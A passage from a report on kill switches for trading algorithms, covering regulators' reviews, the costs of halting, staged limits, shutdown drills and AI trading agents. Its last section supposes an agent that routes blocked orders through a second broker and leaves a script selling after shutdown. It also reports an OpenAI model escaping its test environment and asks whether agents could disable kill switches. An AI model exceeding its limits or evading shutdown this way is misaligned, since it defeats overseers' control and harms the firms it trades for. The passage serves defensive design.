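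Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not specify who was approved to operate each one, which could delay a shutdown. Some annual self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

The published review does not discuss kill switches or shutdown drills. The FCA relied mainly on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings. It does not report watching anyone stop an algorithm. Its findings are therefore good evidence that the ten firms could block many bad orders, but weak evidence about how quickly they could halt a system when each order looked acceptable on its own.

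ESMA's briefing of February 2026 followed an EU-wide check of pre-trade controls, which supervisors carried out in 2024 because of the crash that Citigroup's mistaken order caused in 2022. ESMA now expects firms to limit the total of an algorithm's child orders as well as the size of each one, so that a loop cannot trade more than the parent order specified. Knight had no such limit on the total. ESMA also considers it good practice to retest an algorithm after any change to the logic of its kill switch.

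The briefing is not binding, but it clarifies who can act as an independent check. ESMA gives a firm's IT department as an example of a function that lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader independently. A firm that left a runaway algorithm mainly to its technology staff, as Knight did, would probably fall short of this standard.

### The case against a quick halt

Halting a trading system that is working properly can be expensive. Suppose a model has bought $20 million of bank shares and is about to make an offsetting bet against similar shares when an alarm stops it. If the bank shares have a daily volatility of 2%, half an hour without that bet would typically bring a gain or loss of about $110,000, and a full day about $400,000. A broker that halts its system also leaves clients' orders unfilled, and some clients may not come back.

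A halt also affects other traders. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that they stand ready to buy when others want to sell. If many of them use similar triggers for halting, they may all withdraw at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later reported that many firms' automated systems had paused because prices were moving so fast. Each pause may have been prudent, but together they left so few buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

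Most alarms are also false. Whether a firm should halt at once or investigate first depends on how likely a fault is and how quickly it would lose money. Suppose an investigation takes five minutes and a needless halt costs $500,000. If the fault is real, the firm will have to halt in either case, so investigating first costs it five more minutes of losses. With a probability p of a real fault that loses r dollars a minute, halting at once is the better choice if:

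p × 5r > (1 − p) × 500,000

| Loss per minute if the fault is real | Halt at once if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 91% |
| $100,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | 9% |
| $10 million | 1% |

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million for each minute its router ran, although part of it came from closing the positions afterwards. At that rate, staff should disconnect the system even if they think there is only a 1% chance that it is faulty. If the possible fault would lose $10,000 a minute, they should investigate first unless they are nearly certain the system is faulty. The objection to quick halts therefore holds only for slow faults. Staff may not know at first how fast a fault is losing money, but the speed at which an unexplained position is growing is a good indication.

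A 1% threshold is hard to keep to. A desk that halts whenever the chance of a fault is just above 1% will halt needlessly about 99 times for every real fault it catches. It will still roughly break even, because one real fault costs about as much as 99 needless halts. But the people who stop the system will spend years explaining needless halts, and they may start to wait longer before stopping it.

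### Making a halt cheaper and faster

Firms can reduce the cost of a false alarm by stopping in stages. A firm might send an alert when an unexplained position reaches $50 million, block orders that would enlarge it at $100 million, and disconnect the system at $250 million. If Knight's positions and losses had grown at constant rates, the positions would have reached these limits after roughly 20, 40 and 100 seconds, and disconnecting at $250 million would have kept the loss to about $17 million. Blocking only the orders that enlarge a position lets a sound model finish its hedges. The program that enforces the limits must be separate from the one that sends orders, because a faulty router can't be relied on to identify which orders reduce a position.

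Automatic triggers stop a system without waiting for people to confer. Staff are also spared blame for a needless halt, because the firm agreed on the limit beforehand. But triggers work well only if they are set well. In Citigroup's case, the automatic controls suspended most of the mistaken order but let the rest continue. A $2 million trigger on Knight's 33 Account might have gone off on ordinary days, because the account temporarily held several kinds of positions. To set a better limit, the firm would have had to study the account's normal range.

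Triggers also need maintenance. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, recommends checking that hard blocks stop orders and that temporary increases in limits are reversed on time. FINRA has also found that some brokers had unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks and that others relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked.

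A rehearsal can show whether a shutdown works and how long it takes. Once a quarter, a desk could disconnect a live algorithm on a quiet afternoon, hedge its positions by hand, and record the time and cost. The first attempt may reveal that only one person has the password and that person is away. Regular practice also lets the firm measure the cost of a needless halt instead of relying on the $500,000 assumed here. RTS 6 requires a yearly test, but a test that forms part of the annual stress tests must not disturb live trading, so a firm may learn less from it than from a small live drill.

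Somebody still has to decide when a problem falls outside the triggers. The firm should name that person and a deputy for every hour it trades, and give both the power to halt the system without asking the desk that earns the money. Written instructions could require the person on duty to disconnect the system before looking for the cause if an unexplained position is still growing after two minutes. With that instruction, Knight's engineers would have known which to do first. The firm also has to accept needless halts, because a person who loses a bonus over one will not act quickly next time.

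### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent that can write code and use several accounts is harder to stop because the trading it sets up can continue after the agent is shut down. Suppose a fund tells an agent to reduce its exposure to oil. The agent writes a script that sells oil futures every ten minutes and runs it on a rented server. When one broker rejects an order for being too large, the agent sends the rest through the fund's account at another broker. A supervisor who shuts the agent down will see it stop responding, but the script will keep selling.

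To stop the selling, the fund has to revoke the agent's access at both brokers, cancel the open orders and shut down the script. It then has to work out its position from the brokers' records, because the agent's summary may be incomplete. It may also have to guess what the agent was going to do next. An ordinary algorithm would at least have the unfinished hedge written in its code, but an agent may have decided on it a minute earlier.

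Orders are also harder to trace if the agent uses a trader's login, since the records will show the trader's name. Two security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving agents their own identities. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests listing all of a company's agents and limiting what each can reach, so that the company can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular also suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that monitors them for unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in requests. The gateway resembles the server through which many of the FCA's ten firms send their orders. It would probably stop the oil script too, provided the brokers accept orders only from the gateway.

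An agent might also interfere with the switch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got around the restrictions on its test environment and broken into systems at the machine-learning company Hugging Face. IT Brew asks whether an agent that can do this could also turn off a kill switch. A trading agent might do so just to complete an order, if it treated a block as an obstacle, as the agent in the oil example treated the first broker's limit. The fund should therefore keep the kill switch, the limits and the passwords that control them on systems that the agent cannot change.

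An outside supplier that runs the agent's language model can also switch it off or alter it, which complicates the question of who has authority over the agent. ESMA says a trading firm must be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without the supplier's consent. The firm also has to prepare for the supplier's service failing while the agent holds a half-hedged position.

Existing rules cover part of this. The US guidance on model risk excludes agentic AI, but the market access rule applies to a broker's orders whatever produces them. The law firm Macfarlanes points out in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that the EU's rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a trader approves an agent's orders, if software set their price, size or timing. ESMA acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, but asks firms to cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment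 and to consider the full range of signals an AI system might produce when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that rewrites its own code every day could accumulate such a change within weeks.

Few trading firms seem to face the full problem yet. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, cited the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a while. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the central bank was considering kill switches for trading. A switch for the whole market could stop agents at many firms at once, including agents their owners had lost track of. But it would also interrupt sound hedges at every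 firm, so the authorities would need much stronger evidence of a fault than a single desk needs to switch off its own system.
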